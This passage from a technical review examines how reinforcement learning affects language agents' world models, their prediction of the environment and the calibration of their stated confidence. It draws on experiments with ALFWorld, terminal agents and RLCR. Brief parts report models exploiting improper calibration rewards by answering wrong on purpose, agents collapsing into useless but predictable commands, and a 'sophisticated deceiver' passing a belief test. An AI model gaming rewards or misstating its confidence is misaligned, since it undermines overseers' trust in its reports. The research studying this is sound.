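There is some evidence that real language models resemble the bettor. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave four models clinical evidence about patients. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, and causes of fever and of crying in children, with 200 cases for each task.

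In all 16 combinations of model and task, knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability helped predict the true diagnosis, according to a statistical test of shared information. The stated probability therefore didn't sum up everything that guided the decision. When Yamin and colleagues added the decision to a predictor that already had the stated probability, its squared error fell by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the extra information.

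Part of this effect could be noise. If a model states 60% in one conversation and 70% in the next, both reports are imperfect measurements of a single underlying estimate, and so is a decision made in another conversation. Averaging many reports before testing the decision would show how much of the effect remains. The decisions usually followed the stated probabilities in the right direction. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved clearly towards the actions that make more sense for a sick patient as the stated probability rose. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly broke the pattern.

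The experiment concerns probabilities that models state in words, so it doesn't directly test near-certain token probabilities. But it shows that a model's choices can contain information about the world that its stated probabilities lack.

### What competence doesn't protect

The theorems cover knowledge of how actions change an environment, and only as far as the agent's goals depend on it. For example, a shopping agent has to know what happens when it clicks "buy now", but not how often a reviewer writes "great" rather than "excellent".

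Suppose a competent agent can also predict the wording of nineteenth-century letters. If we replaced those predictions with noise without changing any of the agent's actions, it would succeed at its goals exactly as often. A theorem whose only premise is success at those goals therefore can't rule out the loss of those predictions. Richens and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from the form of their result.

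The same argument applies to several kinds of knowledge that a base model has and an agent may not need:

- the distribution of human text, including the mistakes that people typically make;
- facts that no rewarded task requires;
- accidents so rare that they never change which action is best;
- the behaviour of any part of the environment that the agent can avoid.

Lu and colleagues give web tasks as an example of how little an agent may need to know to succeed. Success often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right variant of an item or submitting the checkout form. An agent that handles that step can succeed even if its model of the rest of the site is completely wrong.

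An agent may also lack knowledge that it would need if its environment changed. Suppose the price and stock level on a website always move together. The transition probabilities are the same whether low stock raises the price or a high price makes the shop hold less stock. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which variable affects the other. The agent might need to know this if the shop started setting prices by hand.

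An agent can therefore become more competent while actually losing predictive knowledge. Training could raise its success at online shopping from 60% to 95% and erase much of the base model's ability to predict how journalists describe elections. This loss wouldn't contradict any theorem, but the theorems don't imply it either.

The base model's skill with text did not guarantee that it could predict the effects of actions. Zhu warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurate dynamics, especially for unfamiliar actions or over many steps. An agent may therefore have become better at predicting its environment even if it now predicts text less well.

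### Which assumptions hold for a language model?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the theorem directly to language agents, citing it as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general-purpose agents. How far that holds depends on the environment. The table compares three cases. Its verdicts are arguments from the definitions, since the theorems don't deal with language models.

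| Assumption | Text alone | Software tool | Human user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Yes, but an enormous number | Yes, in practice | Only as an approximation |
| Every state reachable from every other | No | Only with a reset | No |
| Probabilities stay the same over time | Yes | Only if the software doesn't change | No |
| The agent sees the whole state | Yes | Rarely | No |
| What a world model would predict | How a token extends the text | What a command or click does | How people reply |

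When a model writes an answer without using tools, the text is its whole environment. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines the set of states as every possible filling of the context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of the same length, there are 10^500,000 states, which is finite but far more than any agent could visit. The text only grows, and *Hista and Numca* (2026) specifies that it ends at a stop token or a length limit. The proof requires that the agent be able to return to an earlier state and try again, which it can't do here.

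Fixing that assumption would gain little, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The world model for this environment is the rule that choosing a token adds it to the text, and a model that can no longer predict human writing still satisfies this rule.

We could instead treat the whole response as the action and the grader's verdict as the next state. *CPGD* (2025) describes a response-level version of the problem in which the episode ends after one step and there are no transition probabilities. Adding the verdict would give the agent an outcome to predict, but its goals would still be only one step long. The theorems therefore guarantee almost nothing about what a model trained to answer separate questions knows about the world.

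An agent that browses a website or runs commands is much closer to the agent in the theorems, because its actions have consequences that it must anticipate. But it rarely sees the full state. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent sees its instructions and the current page, and types actions such as a search or a click. The agent can't see the contents of the shop's database.

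Cifuentes's extension to hidden states would apply to the goal "the order is in the database", but it gives no guarantee if the reward depends only on whether a page reads "order confirmed".

Near-certain behaviour can also leave an agent stuck when it cannot fully observe what state it is in. Cifuentes describes an environment in which two states look identical but require different actions. An agent without memory never gets through if it always does the same thing, but eventually does if it acts at random. An agent that remembers its last action can get through without randomness. Language models can usually remember their earlier actions because they read their own history, but *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that agents have access only to a bounded window of it. An agent that is certain about its next action could therefore get stuck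 if the earlier step has dropped out of the window.

Some actions are also irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A test environment that the agent can reset removes this problem, and the probabilities stay fixed if the software doesn't change during the test. The theorems come reasonably close to applying under these conditions.

When an agent talks with a human user, the user's knowledge and mood are hidden, change during the conversation and can't be reset. A developer could treat each new user as a fresh draw from the same population and ask whether the agent encodes the probabilities of different replies. If the agent's goals depended on those replies, as they might in a negotiation, it would need some knowledge of human language to succeed, but only of how people respond to it, not of how they write in general. Training that rewards a single reply and never shows the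 model what the user says next doesn't require even this knowledge.

A prompt can set a language model almost any goal, but the model's choices reveal its probabilities only if the goals include trade-offs where the best choice depends on those probabilities. Even-odds bets on a thousand different coins show only which side of each coin a bettor thinks is more likely. Ten bets on one coin at different odds show more about how likely the bettor thinks that coin is to land heads.

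The goals in the original theorem supply such trade-offs, but Harwood and colleagues consider those goals unnatural, and ordinary benchmarks for language agents don't include a choice between at most 30 successes and more than 30. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient. That is plausible, but someone would have to show it for the tasks developers actually train on.

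A real model's failure rate is hard to measure because it is relative to the best possible agent, which is usually unobservable. If a model completes 60% of its tasks, its shortfall is 40% if perfection is possible and zero if no agent could do better than 60%. The earlier recovery results suggest that complete failure on some goals may matter less, provided the average failure rate is low on the goals that reveal the probabilities.

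If a language agent succeeds across many trade-offs in a stable environment that it can reset, its choices must encode the probabilities those trade-offs depend on, no matter how certain its individual outputs look. A high score on a general benchmark makes such knowledge more likely but doesn't prove it.

### Is a model that only questioning reveals still knowledge?

One might object that a probability someone can infer only by comparing dozens of the agent's choices isn't knowledge in any useful sense. The agent never produces the number and can't tell a user what it is. A lookup table of correct choices would pass the same test. Fitting beliefs to behaviour can also be too easy, because one can assign a belief and preferences even to an agent that acts at random.

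The objection is weaker against the theorems than against belief-fitting in general. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities to within a stated error, and an agent that acts at random would not meet their standard of competence. Their procedure, unlike a probe, is also not trained on labelled examples, so the information about the environment has to come from the agent.

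We also attribute beliefs to people on similar evidence. The bettor's 70% would be just as real if the bettor had never put it into words, because it determines how the bettor responds to new odds. To distinguish this kind of knowledge from a table of memorized choices, a researcher could estimate a probability from the agent's choices on half of the goals and use it to predict the choices on the other half, preferably goals of a different form. For goals it doesn't contain, a table could be right only by chance. If one probability predicted choices over runs of heads, counts of heads and changing payouts, the simplest explanation would be that the agent relies on something that works like an estimate of that probability.

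Yamin and colleagues prove that a test using only an agent's stated beliefs and decisions, with no assumptions about its preferences, can show at most that the decisions are consistent with a nearly rational agent that holds those beliefs. They describe passing as closer to a failure to disprove that the agent holds these beliefs than to proof that it does. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

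The practical side of the objection is harder to answer. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so recovering them all at about seven questions each takes some 14,000 questions. A program can ask that many, but a website has far too many states to cover this way, so a researcher could check only a few important transitions. A patient who asks a medical model for the chance of a disease is not helped by knowledge that guides the model's choices but doesn't appear in its answers, even if thousands of other questions could reveal it.

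## Does reinforcement learning improve or damage prediction of an agent's environment?

We can find out what an agent knows by giving it a situation and an action and having it predict what the environment will return, such as the output of a command or the contents of a drawer. This is quicker than comparing thousands of its choices. It is also easy to do with language-model agents, because they read observations as text and so already assign a probability to every token of each observation.

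The usual reinforcement learning doesn't reward an agent for predicting its environment. A transcript alternates between the agent's actions and the environment's observations, but GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the action tokens only and uses the observations as context for later actions. The model's predictions of observations can still change, because the same weights produce those predictions and the actions. Other methods reward correct predictions or add a loss on the observation tokens, and their results are very different.

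### Rewarding only success

There appear to be few measurements of prediction before and after success-only training. Two papers from 2026 each include one, with success-only training as the baseline for a method that also trains prediction. Both start from models that had already gone through post-training, so they show the effect of further reinforcement learning, not the total change from a base model.

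Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The reward was 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. After 500 steps of GRPO, success on 100 held-out tasks had risen from 34.2% to 54.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 35.3% to 60.3% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then measured the models' log loss on the terminal output in 2,168 transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. GRPO had barely changed this loss, so the agents predicted what commands print about as well as before, even though they had become much better at choosing commands.

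Because another model wrote the transcripts, an agent couldn't score well by running only commands with predictable output. But the evaluation may miss improvements in situations that the agents reach on their own after training. An average over all terminal tokens can also hide a change in the few that matter, such as the word that shows whether a test failed.

The other measurement shows some damage. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the household tasks of ALFWorld. GRPO raised its success rate from 4.1% with plain prompting to 70.0%. But on 256 unseen cases, its perplexity on the true next observation rose from 1.81 to 1.98. Its accuracy at picking the true observation out of eight options also fell from 28% to 22%, with chance at 12.5%. The other seven options were what the environment returned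 for different actions in the same state. The drop in accuracy amounts to only about 15 cases, so its size is uncertain, but the higher perplexity also indicates worse prediction.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's predictions got worse while the terminal agents' did not, possibly because the model was much smaller and its behaviour had to change far more. Nobody has tested this by varying model size and training length separately.

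The theorems show that a competent agent must have a model of its environment, but training that rewards only success needn't improve the agent's predictions. The starting model may already have known enough about drawers and microwaves, and the training may have taught it to use that knowledge. Most household tasks also don't include the trade-offs that force an agent to encode probabilities. And the theorems derive probabilities from an agent's choices, whereas these tests measure them from the observation tokens, which the training didn't reward. An agent could act on a good estimate that these tokens don't express. The two results therefore don't contradict the theorems, but they do count against the looser idea that rewarding an agent for success will also make it a better predictor.

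Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested the link between competence and knowledge more directly, in small reinforcement-learning agents. Each agent partly controlled a hidden finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to its inputs. Allchin knew every automaton, and could therefore compare each agent's reward with the best achievable return, much as the failure rate in the theorems does, and use a probe to look for the true state in the network at each step. Some agents earned high reward without representing the state, but this was rare. We would expect that result if competence usually requires knowledge of the environment, although knowing the current state is less than knowing the transition probabilities.

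Many agents never became competent. The hardest automata were those in which no input takes two different states to the same next state, so an agent that has lost track of the state can't recover it from the inputs alone. The state probe failed on 86 of 103 held-out automata of this type, and in most of these cases the agent's reward was also weak. The theorems apply only to agents that succeed, and training for reward doesn't guarantee success. Other agents encoded the state but still controlled the automaton poorly, so having a model doesn't imply competence, even in these simple machines.

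### Rewarding correct predictions

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve prediction if the model is rewarded for predicting well. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method called RWML, in which a model reads the history and a proposed action, reasons about the action's effect, and writes the next observation. On ALFWorld, a separate embedding model converts the predicted and true observations into vectors, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are similar enough, regardless of success at the task.

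The share of predictions that met the standard rose from 16.8% to 76.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, and from 18.9% to 73.8% for Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. A model might learn to score well on similarity without predicting anything useful, so two people judged 100 predictions per model on each benchmark without knowing which model had written them. They accepted only predictions that contained all the information critical to the task. By this stricter standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench, so most of the improvement was in useful prediction.

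This reward scores only a single guess, however, so it gives the model no reason to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one. In one customer-service example, the trained model considered several possible user replies in its reasoning (the settings were right, the settings were wrong, the user couldn't find them) before choosing one. Its final prediction didn't express this uncertainty, and the score didn't measure it.

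There is little evidence on whether agents' predictions of their environments are calibrated. Most work in this area scores written predictions as right or wrong, or on a scale of quality. The log loss in *ECHO* and the perplexity in the co-training paper assess whole probability distributions, but neither paper checks calibration separately.

Reinforcement learning on the prediction task also damaged other abilities less than SFT did. The RWML paper compared each RWML-trained model with a copy trained by SFT on the same transitions. Training on ALFWorld lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, from 77.3% to 67.2% with SFT and to 74.9% with RWML. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.4% to 71.6% with SFT and did not fall with RWML. Qwen3-8B lost at most 2.4 points on any of six benchmarks with SFT and at most 1.1 with RWML. RWML also made major changes to a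 smaller share of the weights than SFT did.

This agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less when it learns from its own samples. But the SFT copy, unlike the other copy, learned to predict with its reasoning section left empty, because the transitions contain no reasoning to imitate. This may have affected how it answered other questions. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the pattern held for both models and only one specializes in reasoning. The benchmarks test only answers to questions, so they can't show whether either copy still predicts human writing as well as before.

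Training a model to predict one environment can improve its predictions of others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports an experiment in which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with no earlier world-model training was trained with reinforcement learning to predict only terminal output. Its score for terminal predictions, graded by a judge model, rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 steps. Its scores also rose in three domains that were not part of this training: from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to external tools.

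The Qwen team concludes that the training strengthened general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten steps, and so little training on terminal output can't teach a model much about search engines. More likely, the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and quickly learned to present it as a simulation. If so, its low scores at the start underestimated what it knew.

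### Training action and prediction together

Shrivastava and colleagues' method keeps GRPO's loss on the actions and adds a log loss on the terminal output, multiplied by 0.05. It needs no extra data because the transcripts already contain the output. On tasks like those in training, Qwen3-8B's log loss on the larger model's transcripts fell from 0.29 to 0.07, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the true token rose from about 75% to 93%. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. Training only on success had therefore left a good deal of learnable information in the transcripts unused.

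In the household tasks, joint training improved prediction, lowering perplexity from 1.81 to 1.38 and raising accuracy on the eight-way choice to 42%. GRPO alone made prediction worse, raising perplexity to 1.98. A single small network can evidently meet both objectives, at least for these tasks.

Prediction and reinforcement learning objectives can also interfere with each other. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight of the prediction loss to 0.2, the agent in some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent that chooses its own data can reduce its prediction error by learning about the environment or by avoiding the parts it can't predict, and a prediction loss alone doesn't distinguish the two.

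The choice of loss also matters. For an observation token with probability p, Lu, Lin and colleagues use a loss of 1 − p and drop the token from the loss once p exceeds 0.2. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because without the cutoff a model minimizes the expected loss by putting all its probability on the most likely token. But when they replaced it with log loss, which is proper, success on ALFWorld fell from 77.9% to 68.5%, slightly below the 70.0% that GRPO reached without prediction training.

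They attribute this to tokens that no agent could predict, such as the random product codes in WebShop, because log loss produces large gradients on such tokens. But log loss helped the terminal agents, where its weight was only 0.05. In the co-training experiments, the weight starts near 1 for tasks the agent mostly fails and shrinks as the agent improves. The problem may therefore be the weight of log loss relative to the reward, rather than log loss itself.

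### Does better prediction lead to better action?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do no worse than one that can't, and cites Richens and colleagues in support. They prove only that a competent agent must have a model of its environment, which doesn't imply that gaining a model never makes an agent worse. The argument would hold for an agent that could use or ignore its predictions without penalty, but training a network to predict also changes the weights it uses to act.

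Agents often act better after learning to predict their environment. RWML alone raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. Adding success-only training afterwards raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for success-only training without RWML. *ECHO* raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, from 5.2% with GRPO alone to 10.8%. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, reinforcement learning on single-turn predictions, without tool use, improved scores on several multi-step agent benchmarks, including an 11.3-point gain on Claw-Eval.

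Training an agent to predict observations can also lower its task success. SFT on the true next observations lowered success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. Shrivastava and colleagues continued training one of their agents on the prediction loss alone. At the best checkpoint, success rose by 10.0 points on Python-scripting tasks but fell by 3.9 on a broader set of terminal tasks, where the output is less informative about which command to try next.

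Even where success rises, better prediction may not be the cause, since the training changes more than the model's predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit from September 2026, separates the effect of better prediction from the other effects of training by also training agents on false predictions. All the models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and use RWML's procedure, and only the reward differs. One model is rewarded for matching the true next observation. Another is rewarded for matching an observation from a different transition, which looks equally realistic but is wrong. A third is rewarded by coin flip, whatever it writes.

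A judge model then graded each agent's predictions for 1,200 new transitions, and each agent attempted every task 64 times. The table shows the ALFWorld results as percentages, with and without a list of permitted actions in the prompt.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | pass@1, list | pass@64, list | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
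| True observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Wrong observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

After training on wrong observations, the model predicted much worse than it had at the start, but it kept 89% of the improvement in single-attempt success with the list. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations did worst of the three trained agents. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen the true or wrong observation acts as teacher, gave a similar result. Correct predictions fell from 59.1% to 43.8% with wrong observations, while single-attempt success with the list fell only from 29.3% to 26.7%. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, true observations raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7% and single-attempt success only from 0.7% to 1.7%, but the agents succeeded too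 rarely for the comparison to mean much.

Much of the improvement probably came from wasting fewer steps rather than from better foresight. With the list, 63% of the untrained agent's steps executed no action, for example because the command was malformed or impossible at that point, and a quarter of its steps repeated earlier cycles. Coin-flip training reduced these figures to 19.5% and 1.9%. The audit doesn't establish how a random reward does this.

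The comparison at 710 decision points is the closest test of whether predictions guide actions. Compared with the model trained on wrong observations, the model trained on true ones favoured the true next observation over a false one by an extra 9.19 nats, which multiplies the odds by nearly 10,000. Yet after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions. In one transcript, the model trained on wrong observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then did it anyway and completed the task.

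So the predictions these models write on request seem to have little influence on what they do. The models may still use knowledge of consequences when they act. The audit measured prediction with the same prompt it had used in training, and a model could learn to answer that prompt wrongly while it kept its knowledge of microwaves and used it to choose actions.

Two other controls seem to contradict the audit. In one, the RWML researchers rewarded a copy of the model only for well-formed output, and its success on ALFWorld rose only from 13.0% to 15.1%. But GRPO learns from differences in reward between samples for the same prompt. If nearly every output is well formed, nearly every reward is the same and the model hardly changes, whereas coin-flip rewards do differ between samples. The small gain therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from training with uninformative rewards.

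The second control is more informative because every agent was also learning from success, which gave it another way to learn to issue valid commands and stop going in circles. When Lu, Lin and colleagues paired actions with the wrong observations during joint training, the success rate was 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop. This was close to GRPO alone (70.0% and 60.6%) and well below training with the correct pairs (77.9% and 68.6%). The gain from adding prediction training therefore depended mostly on the observations being correct.

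Correct observations added 2.8 points of single-attempt success on ALFWorld in the audit, with the list, and 5.7 points in joint training. Both figures are modest compared with the total gains from training, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to. The joint-training figure is an average over three runs whose results varied by several points, and neither control tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Larger models may make more use of what they predict. In RWML's tests on τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B struggled to turn better prediction into better action, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter model improved substantially.

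## Is poor calibration a necessary price of acting well?

Joint training can teach one small network both to act in an environment and to predict it. Li and colleagues argue that acting conflicts with predicting human text, and that better training methods may reduce this conflict but can't remove it.

### The argument from planning

A base model samples from all the documents that might follow a prompt, and the prompt almost never specifies everything about the desired document. The model also relies heavily on the last few words, so one incoherent token can derail everything after it. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being such a mistake, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

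Li and colleagues compare this to planning in a random environment. Planning is useless if every action leads to the same spread of outcomes, and an agent that can choose its next state freely does at least as well as it would with more randomness. For a language model, much of the randomness comes from its own later tokens, so it benefits from making them predictable. The anchor spans that recur across an RLHF model's answers would then be points it can reliably reach. A text predictor, by contrast, must preserve the real uncertainty in what people write. Li and colleagues conclude that some trade-off is necessary "under fixed capacity".

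This is a good reason for an agent's own text to be predictable, but it doesn't mean the agent must predict other people's text badly. A language model's probabilities depend on the context, so the same model can give its next word a probability of 99% in the middle of its own answer and give no word more than 30% in a stranger's letter. Li and colleagues measured this kind of difference in RLHF models. Those models also predicted human text worse, but the need to plan doesn't explain why.

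Predicting text and acting well conflict when a model has to do both in the same context. After "What is the capital of Australia?", a predictor of web text should give "Sydney" some probability, because people make that mistake, while an agent meant to answer correctly should give it almost none. A cue in the prompt could indicate which role the model should take. Li and colleagues themselves suggest a system that decides when to call a text predictor and when to call an agent. An agent can also state its uncertainty in words. It can be almost certain that its next words will be "I am 60% confident", so planning gives it no reason to misstate its confidence.

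### How much room does acting take?

Two separate networks could act and predict without any trade-off, so the argument depends on the capacity of a single network. If that network has no spare capacity, learning anything new, such as another language, must displace something it learned earlier. Fixed capacity is a problem for acting in particular only if acting well uses a lot of it.

Improving a model's mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning may require training very few parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but trained only a handful of numbers, using fixed random matrices to turn them into changes across the network. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.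 Anyone who stored both settings of the 13 numbers, which take up a few dozen bytes, could switch between the original model and the better reasoner.

Morris and colleagues did not measure text prediction, and even a small change can make it much worse, as a badly chosen temperature does by changing a single number. Their starting model had also already been post-trained, and long agent tasks may require more new knowledge than mathematics does. But if changing 13 parameters did make the model worse at predicting text, the cause would not be a lack of capacity.

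### A reward that pays for guessing

The reward is a more likely cause of overconfident answers. RLVR encourages guessing, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The confidence a model states doesn't affect its reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the reward and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and it earns

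correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when the model states its confidence honestly (q = p), which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

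Without the correctness term, the deliberately wrong answer would score higher, because it has a perfect Brier score while the honest 60% answer loses 0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. The Brier term is safe only if its weight is at most 1. With a weight of 2, an honest answer that has probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly, which earns zero. Adding a log loss to the correctness reward also fails, because its penalties have no limit. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models learn to exploit such rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

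They also prove that rewards of the safe kind are equivalent to a collection of quizzes with different penalties for a wrong answer. Stating 60% amounts to answering in every quiz where a 60% chance makes answering worthwhile and abstaining in the others. Under RLCR, as with the bettor's changed payoffs, the model's reward therefore depends on whether a chance is 60% or 90%.

### Results with the calibration reward

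Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with ordinary RLVR and with RLCR, using each method on HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of these from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and the ECE of the stated confidence.

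| Test | Base model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, after training on it | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on it | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE equaled its error rate, as would happen if it gave near-certain confidence for every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy.

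The RLCR model also had instructions to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34 with the same instructions, and the RLCR model's rose only to 0.09 without them.

After RLCR, the model still had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

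### Does honesty cost accuracy on harder problems?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that calibration training lowered accuracy in competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. When the model had to state a confidence, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after GRPO and 32.8% after RLCR. AIME has only 30 problems, though, and the average gap over five benchmarks was much smaller, 57.4% against 56.5%. GRPO averaged 60.4% when the model did not have to state a confidence, so asking for one lowered average accuracy more than the calibration reward did.

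They also prove that if a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher on correct responses, a training step that improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration, and vice versa. This is because one way to lower average confidence is to make confident responses rarer, which reduces accuracy because those responses are right more often. But the model could instead keep its answers and lower the confidence number it writes after them. The proof concerns the direction of a training step, so it doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof that the best policy under their reward is both accurate and calibrated.

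Ma and colleagues then separated the two objectives by rewarding the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the stated-confidence tokens only for calibration. Average accuracy was 60.8%, as good as GRPO's, and the ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for GRPO's stated confidence. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. Much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and calibration therefore comes from how the training assigns credit to tokens.

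### The algorithm can distort a good reward

A proper scoring rule isn't enough to ensure calibration if the training algorithm changes what the rule rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of samples from each sample's reward, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division causes overconfidence when outcomes are uncertain.

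Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%, with log loss as the penalty. The 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. Its score is therefore 0.15 lower on average, so log loss favors the accurate forecast. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the two gaps equal in size, so only the ranking of the forecasts matters. The 90% forecast ranks first 70% of the time, so GRPO reinforces it on average.

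Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. With the same reward, PPO, RLOO (a simpler algorithm) and GRPO without the division all gave 0.04 or less. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case. So reinforcement learning doesn't in itself produce miscalibration.

Forecasts of world events show the same pattern. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, with a Brier score as the reward. Without extra safeguards, standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% for a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. After longer training with safeguards, the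 version without the division had an expected calibration error of 0.054, down from the original model's 0.089.

A model can even learn to act and forecast better in the same training run. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for news, reads articles and gives probabilities for an event's possible outcomes. On 230 real events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). To separate searching from forecasting, Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles that the agent had found before and after training. These models' Brier scores were slightly better with the later articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the agent had become better at searching. When given identical articles, the trained agent beat its original version by about 0.06, so it had also become better at forecasting.

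### Rewarding agreement between answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that training stated confidence calibrates only how a model reports its confidence. In their tests, an RLCR model often stated different confidences for responses that gave the same answer. Their method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), instead trains how often the model gives each answer.

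CSR samples eight responses to a question and compares their meanings. Each correct response gets the usual reward of 1, plus a bonus equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it. Each wrong response gets only a bonus, equal to the share of the other seven that disagree with it. If five responses give the right answer, each gets a bonus of 4/7. A wrong answer that appears twice gets 6/7 each time, and one that appears once gets the full bonus of 1. These bonuses are multiplied by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

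At test time, a model's confidence is exp(−H), where H is the entropy over the meanings of its sampled answers. Confidence is 1 if all samples agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. The table shows the average ECE and AUROC over HotpotQA, which the models trained on, and three other question sets. The RLCR figures use the model's stated confidence in a single answer, so comparing them with the others is less direct.

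| Model | Before training | RLVR | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.163, 0.702 | 0.108, 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.199, 0.703 | 0.111, 0.868 |
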